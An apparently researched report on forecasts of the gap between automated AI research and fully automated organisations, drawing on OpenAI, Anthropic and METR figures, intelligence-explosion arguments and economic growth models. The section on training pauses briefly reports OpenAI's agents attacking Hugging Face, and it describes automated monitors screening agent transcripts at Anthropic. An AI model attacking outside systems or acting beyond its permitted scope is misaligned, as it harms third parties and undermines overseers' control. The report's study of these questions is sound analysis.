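# From automated research to automated organisations: forecasts of the time between them

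## The two stages and how to measure the time between them

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) divide its future effect on work into two stages. In the first, AI systems take over research and development, above all the research that improves AI. In the second, they do all the work of whole organisations, such as companies, hospitals and government departments. Some forecasters expect a few years between the two stages, some expect decades, and some doubt that the stages will come in that order. The longer the interval, the more warning automated research will give workers and governments of the second stage.

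Hardly anyone has directly forecast the time between the two stages. Forecasters usually predict a date for one of the stages, or for two events that resemble them, and they do not all choose the same events. Much of the disagreement about the length of the interval is therefore about when it starts and ends.

### Automated AI research

AI research is automated when AI systems do the research and engineering that improve AI, and the work would slow little or not at all if the human researchers left. The second condition is harder to meet. A laboratory where AI writes nearly all the code but people decide what the code is for has not reached this stage.

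OpenAI uses a framework from the research institute Epoch AI to sort the work of its coding agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) into six phases: choosing research directions, designing approaches, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating findings. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the company's researchers used agents more and more between January and August 2026, but agents rarely did high-level planning. As long as people do most of that planning, the pace of research depends on them, however fast the other phases become.

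A dated goal can sound like this stage but fall short of it. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", which works under human direction, and that it aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Fortune (2026) described the researcher as a system that would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. That description still allows for some human input, so OpenAI could meet its goal and still need its staff. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company still described humans as central to AI development in November 2026.

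Research on AI is only a small part of research and development. It relies on code, data and compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems and test ideas. Researchers can start an experiment by typing a command and get the result as a number. A trial of a heart drug, by contrast, needs patients and years of waiting, and plant breeding needs growing seasons. An AI system that could do everything in an AI laboratory might be of modest use in these other fields.

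Most forecasts date only the automation of research on AI, and much of the policy discussion has the same focus. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers AI research and development. It notes that some observers take the growing use of AI inside the laboratories as evidence that full automation is coming. Forecasts about science in general do not necessarily predict automation. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. It counted discoveries that AI helps people make as well as those it makes alone, so a chemist's discovery made with an AI assistant could fulfil the forecast without chemistry being automated.

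### Full organisational automation and its weaker versions

Full organisational automation means that AI does all the work of an organisation, including its direction and coordination. People might still own the organisation or buy from it, but they would not set its budget, settle disputes between its departments or repair its buildings. This is a demanding standard for most organisations because physical work requires robots as well as software. A firm that sells software and has no office could meet it long before a hospital does.

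Many forecasts that sound like this one have a weaker end point, such as AI doing all the work that people do at a screen. According to Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted something close to this in February 2026. He said AI would completely automate white-collar work within a year to 18 months. That would leave few people at an insurance company, but a hotel would still have its cooks and cleaners.

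The other weaker end point is when AI directs people who do the physical work. A warehouse would qualify if software planned the day, assigned the shifts and dealt with suppliers while people lifted the boxes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a claim of this kind about the top job at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, as Angelo also reported. He predicted that a superintelligence would "at some point on its development curve" run a major company better than any executive, himself included. He said early versions of superintelligence were perhaps a couple of years away, but he gave no date for when one would outperform executives.

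Both of these end points can arrive without robots that can do manual work such as unblocking a drain, so an interval that ends at either will tend to be shorter than one that ends at full organisational automation. Some claims describe less automation than either end point requires. In Axios' *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* (2026), Altman said that with GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, "you can start and run a small business effectively". In that case a person still has the idea, makes the decisions and is responsible for them, while the AI replaces employees the owner might otherwise have hired.

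### Capability and adoption

Each stage has two possible dates, one for when AI could do the work if people used it (capability) and one for when organisations actually hand the work over (adoption). Suppose that next March an AI system becomes able to keep a dentist's accounts as well as her bookkeeper does. The dentist likes her bookkeeper, has a contract with him until December, and is unsure who answers to the tax office if the software makes a mistake, so she switches only when he retires four years later. The capability date is next March and the adoption date is four years after that, even if the software stays the same throughout.

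An organisation consists of many such arrangements, and the people who build AI do not expect all of them to change at once. OpenAI's November 2025 statement called the gap between how most people use AI and what it can already do "immense". Altman drew the same distinction about his own job in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler. He thought AI might be "pretty good pretty soon" at most of a chief executive's decisions, but that society and the people inside the organisation might take much longer to become comfortable with it. He compared this to a patient wanting a human doctor even when the AI doctor is better.

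Slow adoption does not explain every delay. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from a wide range of occupations, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. Epoch AI's explanation is that GDPval does not fully capture what it set out to measure. If that is right, the effects are muted partly because the models cannot yet do the jobs, even though they can do the tasks on the test.

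Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, complicates the distinction further. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he argued that AI can learn to handle unusual cases but will often have to learn them "within real organizations doing real tasks", and that this limits the speed of progress. On his account, the dentist's software becomes competent only after making mistakes in several real practices, and their owners may be unwilling to take part. Capability then depends on adoption, so better AI research alone cannot remove the delay.

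### OpenAI's five levels

The best-known scheme that puts the two stages in sequence comes from OpenAI. In July 2024 the company showed its employees a scale of five levels for tracking progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that OpenAI uses for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Bloomberg broke the story, and other outlets carried the details:

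1. Chatbots, which converse in ordinary language.
2. Reasoners, which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools.
3. Agents, which can spend several days taking actions for a user.
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organisation.

Levels four and five only loosely resemble the two stages. The wording of level four above comes from Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI*, and an AI that aids invention may be no more than a good assistant. NDTV's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward Human-Level Problem Solving* describes level four as AI that can come up with new innovations, which is a much greater ability. Neither version mentions research on AI in particular.

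The scale orders the levels but sets no times between them, so the step from Innovators to Organizations could take six months or forty years and still be consistent with it. OpenAI's executives told staff that the company was at level one and about to reach level two, but they gave no dates for the later levels. NDTV described the levels as a work in progress that OpenAI might change after hearing from employees, investors and its board.

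OpenAI does not appear to have dated either of the last two levels by name since then, but it has dated related milestones. The discoveries it expected in 2026 and 2028 belong somewhere around level four, as does the automated AI researcher it wants by March 2028. The closest thing to a date for level five is an answer Altman gave Cowen in October 2025. Cowen asked when AIs would do 85 percent of the running of one significant division of OpenAI, and Altman replied, "Some small single-digit number of years, not very far." He said an AI chief executive for the whole company would clearly come "someday". Together, these statements suggest that a mostly automated division would arrive at roughly the same time as the automated researcher, and so that the interval is short. But Altman's estimate covers only one division, and the remaining 15 percent could well include the direction and coordination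 that separate an organisation from a collection of tasks.

*People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's more recent statement from November 2026, takes a different approach to measuring progress. It proposes shared safety thresholds based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Perplexity does not directly show which kinds of work a model could take over, so it cannot replace the last two levels as a guide to the time between the two stages.

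Critics found faults with the scale when it appeared. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, observed that it mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would declare AGI at level four, at level five or at some level still to come. She also thought that the company might skip a level or two. Axios suspected that the AI companies had only replaced one set of vague terms with another.

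A more basic objection is that a system at the top levels would already exceed human ability, although the scale is supposed to lead up to human-level AI. No single person can do the work of an organisation. A system that can do it has the combined skills of the lawyers, engineers and accountants, and works faster than any of them and without breaks. If the level before that requires inventing things that people have failed to invent, the scale passes human level somewhere around its middle, and no level marks the point. The objection is weaker for level five, because a thousand copies of a merely competent AI might run an ordinary company, much as a thousand competent people do, without any single copy being superhuman. But level four then looks out of place, because a single system would need more ability for it than for level five.

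If competence is enough to run an organisation, the order of OpenAI's stages is in doubt. Many organisations, such as grocery shops and taxi companies, need people to order stock, dispatch drivers or handle complaints, but don't need inventors. An AI could conceivably do all of that work without ever having a new idea. Google DeepMind's researchers avoided this problem in their own scale, which Goldman sets beside OpenAI's, by ranking how well a system performs, from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman", rather than which kind of job it does. OpenAI's sequence needs a further reason to think that invention comes before organisation, and that organisation then follows.

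### Good's argument

The usual reason goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine than people can, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. AI companies now pursue a version of this idea called recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design and build their successors with little human help. Good's machine already surpasses people at everything, including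 running companies, so his argument leaves hardly any interval to measure. An AI that is excellent at AI research but mediocre elsewhere would quickly reach that level only if each improvement did not make the next much harder to find, and if skill at improving AI turned into skill at everything else without long practice in the world. Many people have since questioned Good's argument, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky noted when he quoted Good's paragraph.

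### Why one cannot subtract the medians

Forecasters usually publish a median date for each event, meaning a date that the event is as likely to come before as after. Subtracting one median from the other can give a badly misleading estimate of the interval, even when both end points are fixed.

Take a forecaster who thinks that three futures are equally likely:

| | Automated AI research | Full organisational automation | Gap |
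|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 2028 | 2040 | 12 years |
| Future B | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
| Future C | 2040 | 2042 | 2 years |
| Median | 2030 | 2040 | 2 years |

The median dates for the two stages are ten years apart, but the median gap between the stages is two years, and no future in the table has a ten-year gap. Subtracting the median dates mixes two futures, because the 2030 date for automated research comes from future B and the 2040 date for automated organisations comes from future A.

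Subtracting the medians can also understate the gap. If the three futures instead had dates of 2028 and 2040, 2040 and 2041, and 2042 and 2060, the medians would be 2040 and 2041, one year apart. The gaps would be twelve years, one year and eighteen years, with a median of twelve. A reader who subtracted the medians would expect automated organisations to follow almost immediately, and would be wrong in two of the three futures.

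Averages do not have this defect. In the table, the average dates differ by five years, which is also the average gap. But an average needs a date for every possible future, so a forecaster who gives even a small chance to "never" cannot calculate one. A median can still be calculated when some of the futures are "never", which is a good reason to publish it but does not justify subtracting one median from another.

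The remedy is to ask how much longer the second stage will take if automated AI research arrives in a given year. A model that dates both events in each simulated future gives this gap directly. A survey gives it only if the same people date both events and say how one date depends on the other. If different groups dated the two events, their published medians do not determine the gap.

### The answers under dispute

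One view is that automated organisations will follow automated research within a few years, because automated AI research will soon produce AI that is better than people at nearly all mental work, and running an organisation is mostly mental work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is close to this view. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when coding will be fully automated and then when superintelligence will arrive, which the group defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecast ends at that capability, so a forecaster who accepts its dates must still add the time companies take to hand over the work and the time robots take to arrive, or argue that a superintelligence would make both short.

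Another answer is that automated organisations will come only decades after automated research. Its supporters can point to the obstacles that Narayanan describes, to physical work, and to customers and laws that insist on a human being. They can also cite survey results, but only with caution. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), an online analysis, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for AI that can do all tasks and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. The analysis attributes the gap of about 70 years to the definitions. The gap is also just one median minus another, and it does not start at automated AI research. Some sceptics go further. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* covers a debate between Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when AI could sustain itself and keep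 growing without any humans, which is a stricter end point than the automation of a single organisation. Cotra thought this was nearly imminent, while Lee thought it might never happen.

The remaining answer is that broad automation comes before automated AI research or at about the same time. Choosing what to investigate may be among the last skills AI learns, and much ordinary work does not require this skill. AI may also need the money and experience gained from ordinary work before it can improve much further. In that case, the gap would be zero or negative, and a government that waited until AI laboratories no longer needed human researchers before preparing for automated companies would prepare too late.

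## What OpenAI and Anthropic report about AI doing their research

The time between automated research and automated organisations starts when AI research no longer needs human researchers, so any forecast of it depends on how near that point is. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on how much of their research AI does, and in November the evaluation organisation METR published an outside assessment of Anthropic. AI does a large and growing share of the work at both companies, but people still set the goals.

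### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced an automated research intern, which by OpenAI's own measurements met a goal the company had set the previous autumn. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) uses the word "intern" for a system that can carry out a clearly specified piece of research, even one that would take an experienced colleague a few days. For example, a researcher might ask it why a model does worse on long documents and come back later to a set of experiments and a chart. The researcher still decides whether the question is worth asking and what to do about the answer. OpenAI's staff also set the company's research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company says that even the automated AI researcher it plans for March 2028 would work under human supervision.

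OpenAI reports that by mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation. Before June, their total had been lower than the humans'. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The total includes unproductive time, so an agent that spends eight hours looking for a nonexistent bug adds a full workday.

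Success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. Since that figure leaves out the failures, agents must have completed fewer than half of all such tasks alone. An intervention could be anything from correcting a file name to rescuing the agent from a dead end, so the figure does not show how much the help mattered. Still, it fits poorly with the idea of an intern who works alone for a few days and returns with a result.

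Other signs are small but concrete. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell so far during 2026 that one team stopped. The number of experiments per experimenter reached a record in August, although OpenAI's compute had also grown, which allows more experiments whether people or agents write the code. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, the steep rise in the use of agents is poor evidence that they have become better researchers.

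### Anthropic's index of research automation

Anthropic published its own figures eleven days after OpenAI, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The main one comes from a prototype that the company calls the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. Based on the description in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Anthropic's own account, the company builds it in four steps:

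1. Anthropic collects records of its research and development work, including Slack messages and other internal documents.
2. It takes a scale of automation from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop).
3. Anthropic's own models rate the work in the records on this scale.
4. Anthropic reports what share of the work falls at each level.

"Leads" is the label for AL4, the level at which AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. An engineer might write "cut the memory this training job needs", and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would work out how, make the changes and test them. Claude led under 1 percent of the work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. At AL3, the level below, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above in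 August, so about two thirds was at AL3.

None of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5. To reach that level, Claude would have to notice the memory problem itself, decide it was worth fixing, and deploy the fix without anyone's involvement. The rise to 26 percent therefore reflects a shift from close direction to looser supervision. Anthropic could have all of its work at AL4 and still need people to start every task.

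A share of the work is also different from a gain in speed. If the 26 percent took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, Anthropic would finish in 74 percent of the time, or about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

Using a Claude model as the rater is a weakness, because it may give too much credit to a Claude model's work when it reads a Slack thread about it. People may also be more likely to post about an agent's successes than about the time they spent fixing its mistakes. An outside rater with the same records could test for bias in the rating but not in what people chose to post.

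### Code, speed and judgement

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that as of May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding tool Claude Code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

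The company also gives each new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025. Clark's *Automating AI Research* reports that later models reached 16.5 times in November and 30 times in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. These figures leave little doubt that Claude is very good at this kind of work, though they don't show how far a person could get in a month.

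This work is unusually well suited to automation, however, because Anthropic fixes the goal in advance, each attempt is cheap, and the result is a number. The same conditions held in a more ambitious experiment, in which Claude agents investigated whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible scores. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

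The outcome was different when the work was judged by experts rather than by a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished work. The agents did the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results. Two case studies cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest that an agent can complete all the visible steps of a research project without producing research that a specialist would accept.

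Anthropic has tried to measure part of what researchers call research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from their results. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's. It preferred Claude's suggestion in 51 percent of cases in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The increase is evidence of progress, but the percentages themselves mean little because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement. Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement when choosing goals.

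### Whether the pace has doubled

Although AI does much of the work, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress for most of 2026. In a survey, its research staff estimated that their output with Mythos Preview was about four times what it would have been without AI. The company then estimated that doubling its overall progress this way would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. By September its estimate of the speed-up had risen. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, cites a figure of at least 1.5 times from the technical documentation for the model Opus 5.5.

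For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI.

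METR's estimate differs from Anthropic's earlier figures partly because METR could include several models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included.

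The figure is uncertain for two further reasons. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a computer can grade, and that Anthropic's earlier progress may look slower in the data than it was. Outsiders cannot settle either point, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

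The doubling applies to progress in the models' overall capabilities, which depend on both compute and software. It therefore differs from the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster software improves with AI help than with human researchers alone. If compute and software had each contributed half of the earlier progress, and compute's contribution stayed the same, software would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. No one has published the real proportions for Anthropic, but the example shows how a modest overall acceleration can include a larger one in software.

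Employees' impressions are a much worse guide. In informal Slack polls, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and a programmer who works 12 times as fast still has to wait for a training run. Anthropic estimates that doubling the overall pace would take a productivity uplift of around 40 times. Redwood Research rejects this estimate in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and guesses that speeding up each researcher about 5 times would be enough. The November figures fit Redwood's guess better, because the pace seems to have roughly doubled while staff claimed a gain of 12 times, which was probably an overestimate.

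METR had anticipated this kind of result. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses one of Anthropic's risk reports, objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that research would speed up substantially before AI could do all of it. Anthropic's researchers told METR that most progress still comes from people working with AI rather than AI working alone. So the company may already be approaching the first stage faster than its progress in 2024 and 2025 suggests, although it still needs all its researchers.

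### What the evidence can and cannot settle

More figures of this kind may not end the disagreement about when the first stage will arrive. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner and colleagues report this as a main finding of a July 2025 workshop with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Optimists there expected rapid progress to AI far beyond human ability, and sceptics expected slower progress that would level off while people were still better at some important things. Each group could explain away evidence for the other's view. If a model struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics saw a limit to its general intelligence, while optimists saw poor software tools that someone would soon fix. If AI took over more tasks, optimists expected it to speed up the automation of the rest, while sceptics replied that AI was taking the tasks that are easiest to specify and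 check.

The participants also differed in how they pictured automation. In one picture, AI takes over more and more of the research, each gain speeds up the next, and obstacles are soon overcome. In a less dramatic version, AI still takes over the research, but progress levels off because even increasing effort yields too little improvement. Other participants thought that a few tasks AI cannot do, such as devising whole research programmes, would limit the pace of everything else. Others expected people to keep finding new kinds of work that research needs and AI cannot do, so everyone could remain necessary even if progress was very fast.

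A doubled pace at Anthropic is compatible with all of these pictures. Choosing between them would require knowing what happens as the easy tasks run out. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and Anthropic removed the analysis behind it.

The workshop report arranges the tasks of AI research on a ladder, from bottom to top: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. It identifies benchmarks only for the bottom two rungs. It warns that there may be little evidence of progress on the upper rungs until shortly before AI research is fully automated, so a laboratory could look far from the first stage until it had almost reached it. As a partial remedy, the report suggests tracking how quickly AI moves from one rung to the next. Claude's speed-up test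 belongs at the bottom of the ladder, where there has been great progress, and its comparison of next steps is an early attempt to measure something higher up.

Only the companies can observe some of the most useful signs. A laboratory that trusted AI's research taste would devote more of its compute to AI-designed experiments. One that expected to automate engineering soon might stop hiring junior engineers while still recruiting scientists. Toner and colleagues note that the public depends almost entirely on what companies volunteer, and that companies may consider investors when deciding what to share. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment came out.

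The report also describes a disagreement that matters more for the length of the interval than for its starting date. Some participants thought it obvious that AI good enough to automate AI research would be good at most other things, including running companies. Others expected it to need large amounts of data or long periods of trial and error in each new field, which would mean a lag between automated laboratories and large effects elsewhere. The answer depends partly on sample efficiency, meaning how little data a system needs to learn a new task, which none of the figures from OpenAI or Anthropic measures. The interval would be short if an AI could learn a freight company's business from a month of its emails, and much longer if it had to learn from a few thousand lost shipments.

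### Two forecasts of the first stage

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement at about 30 percent by the end of 2027 and over 60 percent by the end of 2028. He means an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor by itself. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30 percent in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (spring 2026), up from his earlier estimate of about 15 percent. Both forecasts concern what AI systems will be able to do, and both describe a more capable system than an automated coder, which replaces only the programmers.

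Clark's case rests on public evidence, mostly test results. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI can reproduce a published paper's results from the paper's code and data. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent in December 2025. In PostTrainBench, AI agents train small language models to do better on a set of tests. The best agents scored 25 to 28 percent, compared with 51 percent for versions trained by human experts. Clark adds that AI systems have begun to manage teams of other AI systems, and that companies that aim to automate research are receiving a lot of money.

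He concedes that AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas. In one project he cites, mathematicians used a Google model on about 700 open problems and got 13 solutions, only one of which they considered interesting. But he thinks AI research rarely needs such ideas, because most of it consists of making a system larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and making it larger again. He argues that an uncreative AI could do that and so could keep improving itself, though more slowly than an inventive one.

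Greenblatt was impressed by AI's performance on a narrower set of tasks, software projects whose results are easy and cheap to check. He found that AI could do projects of this kind that would take people months. The AI first writes a large set of tests, then works on the program until it passes them, so a bad decision along the way rarely ruins the result. On two very large projects of this kind, his agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work.

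Greenblatt also gave the same setup a difficult AI research problem where much of the easy improvement had already been made. It made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress, and was poor at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue. He thinks most research at AI companies is more like this second case, because checking a result takes expensive experiments or good judgement. To use compute as well as the best human experts, an AI would need to match their research taste, which he thought was at least several years away at the current rate of progress.

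Clark and Greenblatt disagree mainly about how much of AI research an AI can do by persistence. If Clark is right that most of it is a long series of repairs, AI can do most of the work with the skills it already has. If Greenblatt is right, each repair involves choosing which expensive experiment to run, and an AI with poor research taste will run out of compute before it succeeds. Clark works for a company that profits from the belief that AI is advancing quickly, so his evidence is worth checking, but it consists of results that anyone can look up.

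METR's assessment came out after both forecasts. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, compared with METR's estimate of about 2. This is a reason to expect the first stage sooner than Greenblatt did, but it is weaker than it appears, because METR's figure comes largely from tasks that are easy to grade, where Greenblatt already expected AI to do best. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that each gain will keep producing the next, and whether this will happen is a separate, difficult question.

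Clark also thinks the evidence for automated research points equally to AI that can run businesses on its own. He expects companies with many computers and few people to take a growing share of the economy, but gives no date. If both tasks require the same skills, AI should be able to run businesses soon after it can automate research, and most of the remaining delay would come from adoption and from work in the physical world.

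### How pauses could delay the first stage

All of these forecasts could be wrong if companies pause training, largely regardless of what AI can do. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In late September it again paused training of its most capable models and shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October.

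During a pause of this kind, research continues on other models. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its strongest model, to more secure environments, after early evidence that it might have critical cyberattack abilities. In the following week the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent. Because the other models were already using roughly three times as much computing, that rise offset about 85 percent of the loss.

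A rule that keeps a laboratory's strongest model away from research tools can hold back automated research even while capability grows, because that model is usually the one that would help researchers most. Safety rules may also put people back into the process. In August about 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Automated monitors checked all their actions, and one of these systems flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People saw about 50 of those. If the company stopped trusting the monitors and wanted people to read a tenth of the flagged transcripts, they would have to read 10,000 a week, and their reading speed would limit the pace of research.

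On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already called on companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic expects its measurements to change if the companies coordinate. But METR's estimate of a doubled pace is for October, after both appeals, so the appeals are not yet evidence of a delay.

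Holding back a release has a different effect from pausing training. If a company withholds a model from the public but keeps using it for its own research, the first stage can still arrive on time, while hospitals and insurers wait longer for the models that would automate them, so the interval between the stages grows. If the company stops using the model entirely because it can't trust the model to follow instructions, the first stage is also delayed, and the interval may hardly change.

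## Economic models of automated research and its spread

Anthropic's faster pace in 2026 points to an early first stage only if each gain in AI helps to produce the next one. Economists study this process with equations they first wrote to describe the growth of whole economies. Some of their models cover only AI research, but those that also include its effects on the rest of the economy are more useful for estimating how soon full organisational automation could follow.

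### How research can speed itself up

In the software feedback loop, better AI does more AI research without needing more chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) divides the loop into two parts: AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they get better and faster at the work, and this workforce then builds systems that enlarge it further. Meanwhile, the easy discoveries run out, so progress speeds up only if the feedback loop is strong enough to outweigh this.

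The usual equation goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same result takes half the compute. Let E be research effort. Then:

growth rate of A = c · E^λ · A^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall speed. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. It is normally below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. For example, a laboratory can remove the duplicated text from its training data only once, and must then look for a less obvious improvement.

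If the research staff never grows, E is constant and progress slows. With β at 0.5, each doubling of A takes about 1.4 times (2^0.5) as long as the one before. Laboratories have so far avoided this slowdown by hiring more people and buying more chips.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Replacing E with A in the equation makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). A higher growth rate means a shorter doubling time, so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if this ratio is below 1, which happens when λ is larger than β. (The AI Futures Project also uses a doubling ratio in its forecast.)

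Small differences in the exponents lead to very different futures, as two cases show. In both, the first doubling takes a year:

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 times | 1.15 times |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 6 months | 4 years |
| Total for the first ten doublings | 7.5 years | 20 years |

The acceleration in the left-hand column is gentle at first, but the doubling times shrink so steadily that an infinite number of them fit into about 15 years. Mathematicians call the end of that period a singularity. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real one. Researchers usually assume that the equation will stop fitting before then, just as exponential growth stops fitting an animal population that runs out of food.

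The ratio also leaves out the jump in effort when AI first takes over. If a laboratory's research effort suddenly rose tenfold, progress in the right-hand case would become about 3.2 times (10^0.5) as fast. Progress would then slow with every doubling, but it would take more than four years to return to its old pace, and by then the software would be about 300 times as efficient. Even a weakening feedback loop could therefore make the second stage arrive much sooner.

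Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, combined this initial jump with the returns to further research and the distance to the physical limits of efficiency. They estimated a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. The estimate starts from AI that can fully automate AI research, so it describes what happens just after the first stage. It covers only progress in AI, which is not the same as equally fast change in hospitals.

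### What the measurements suggest

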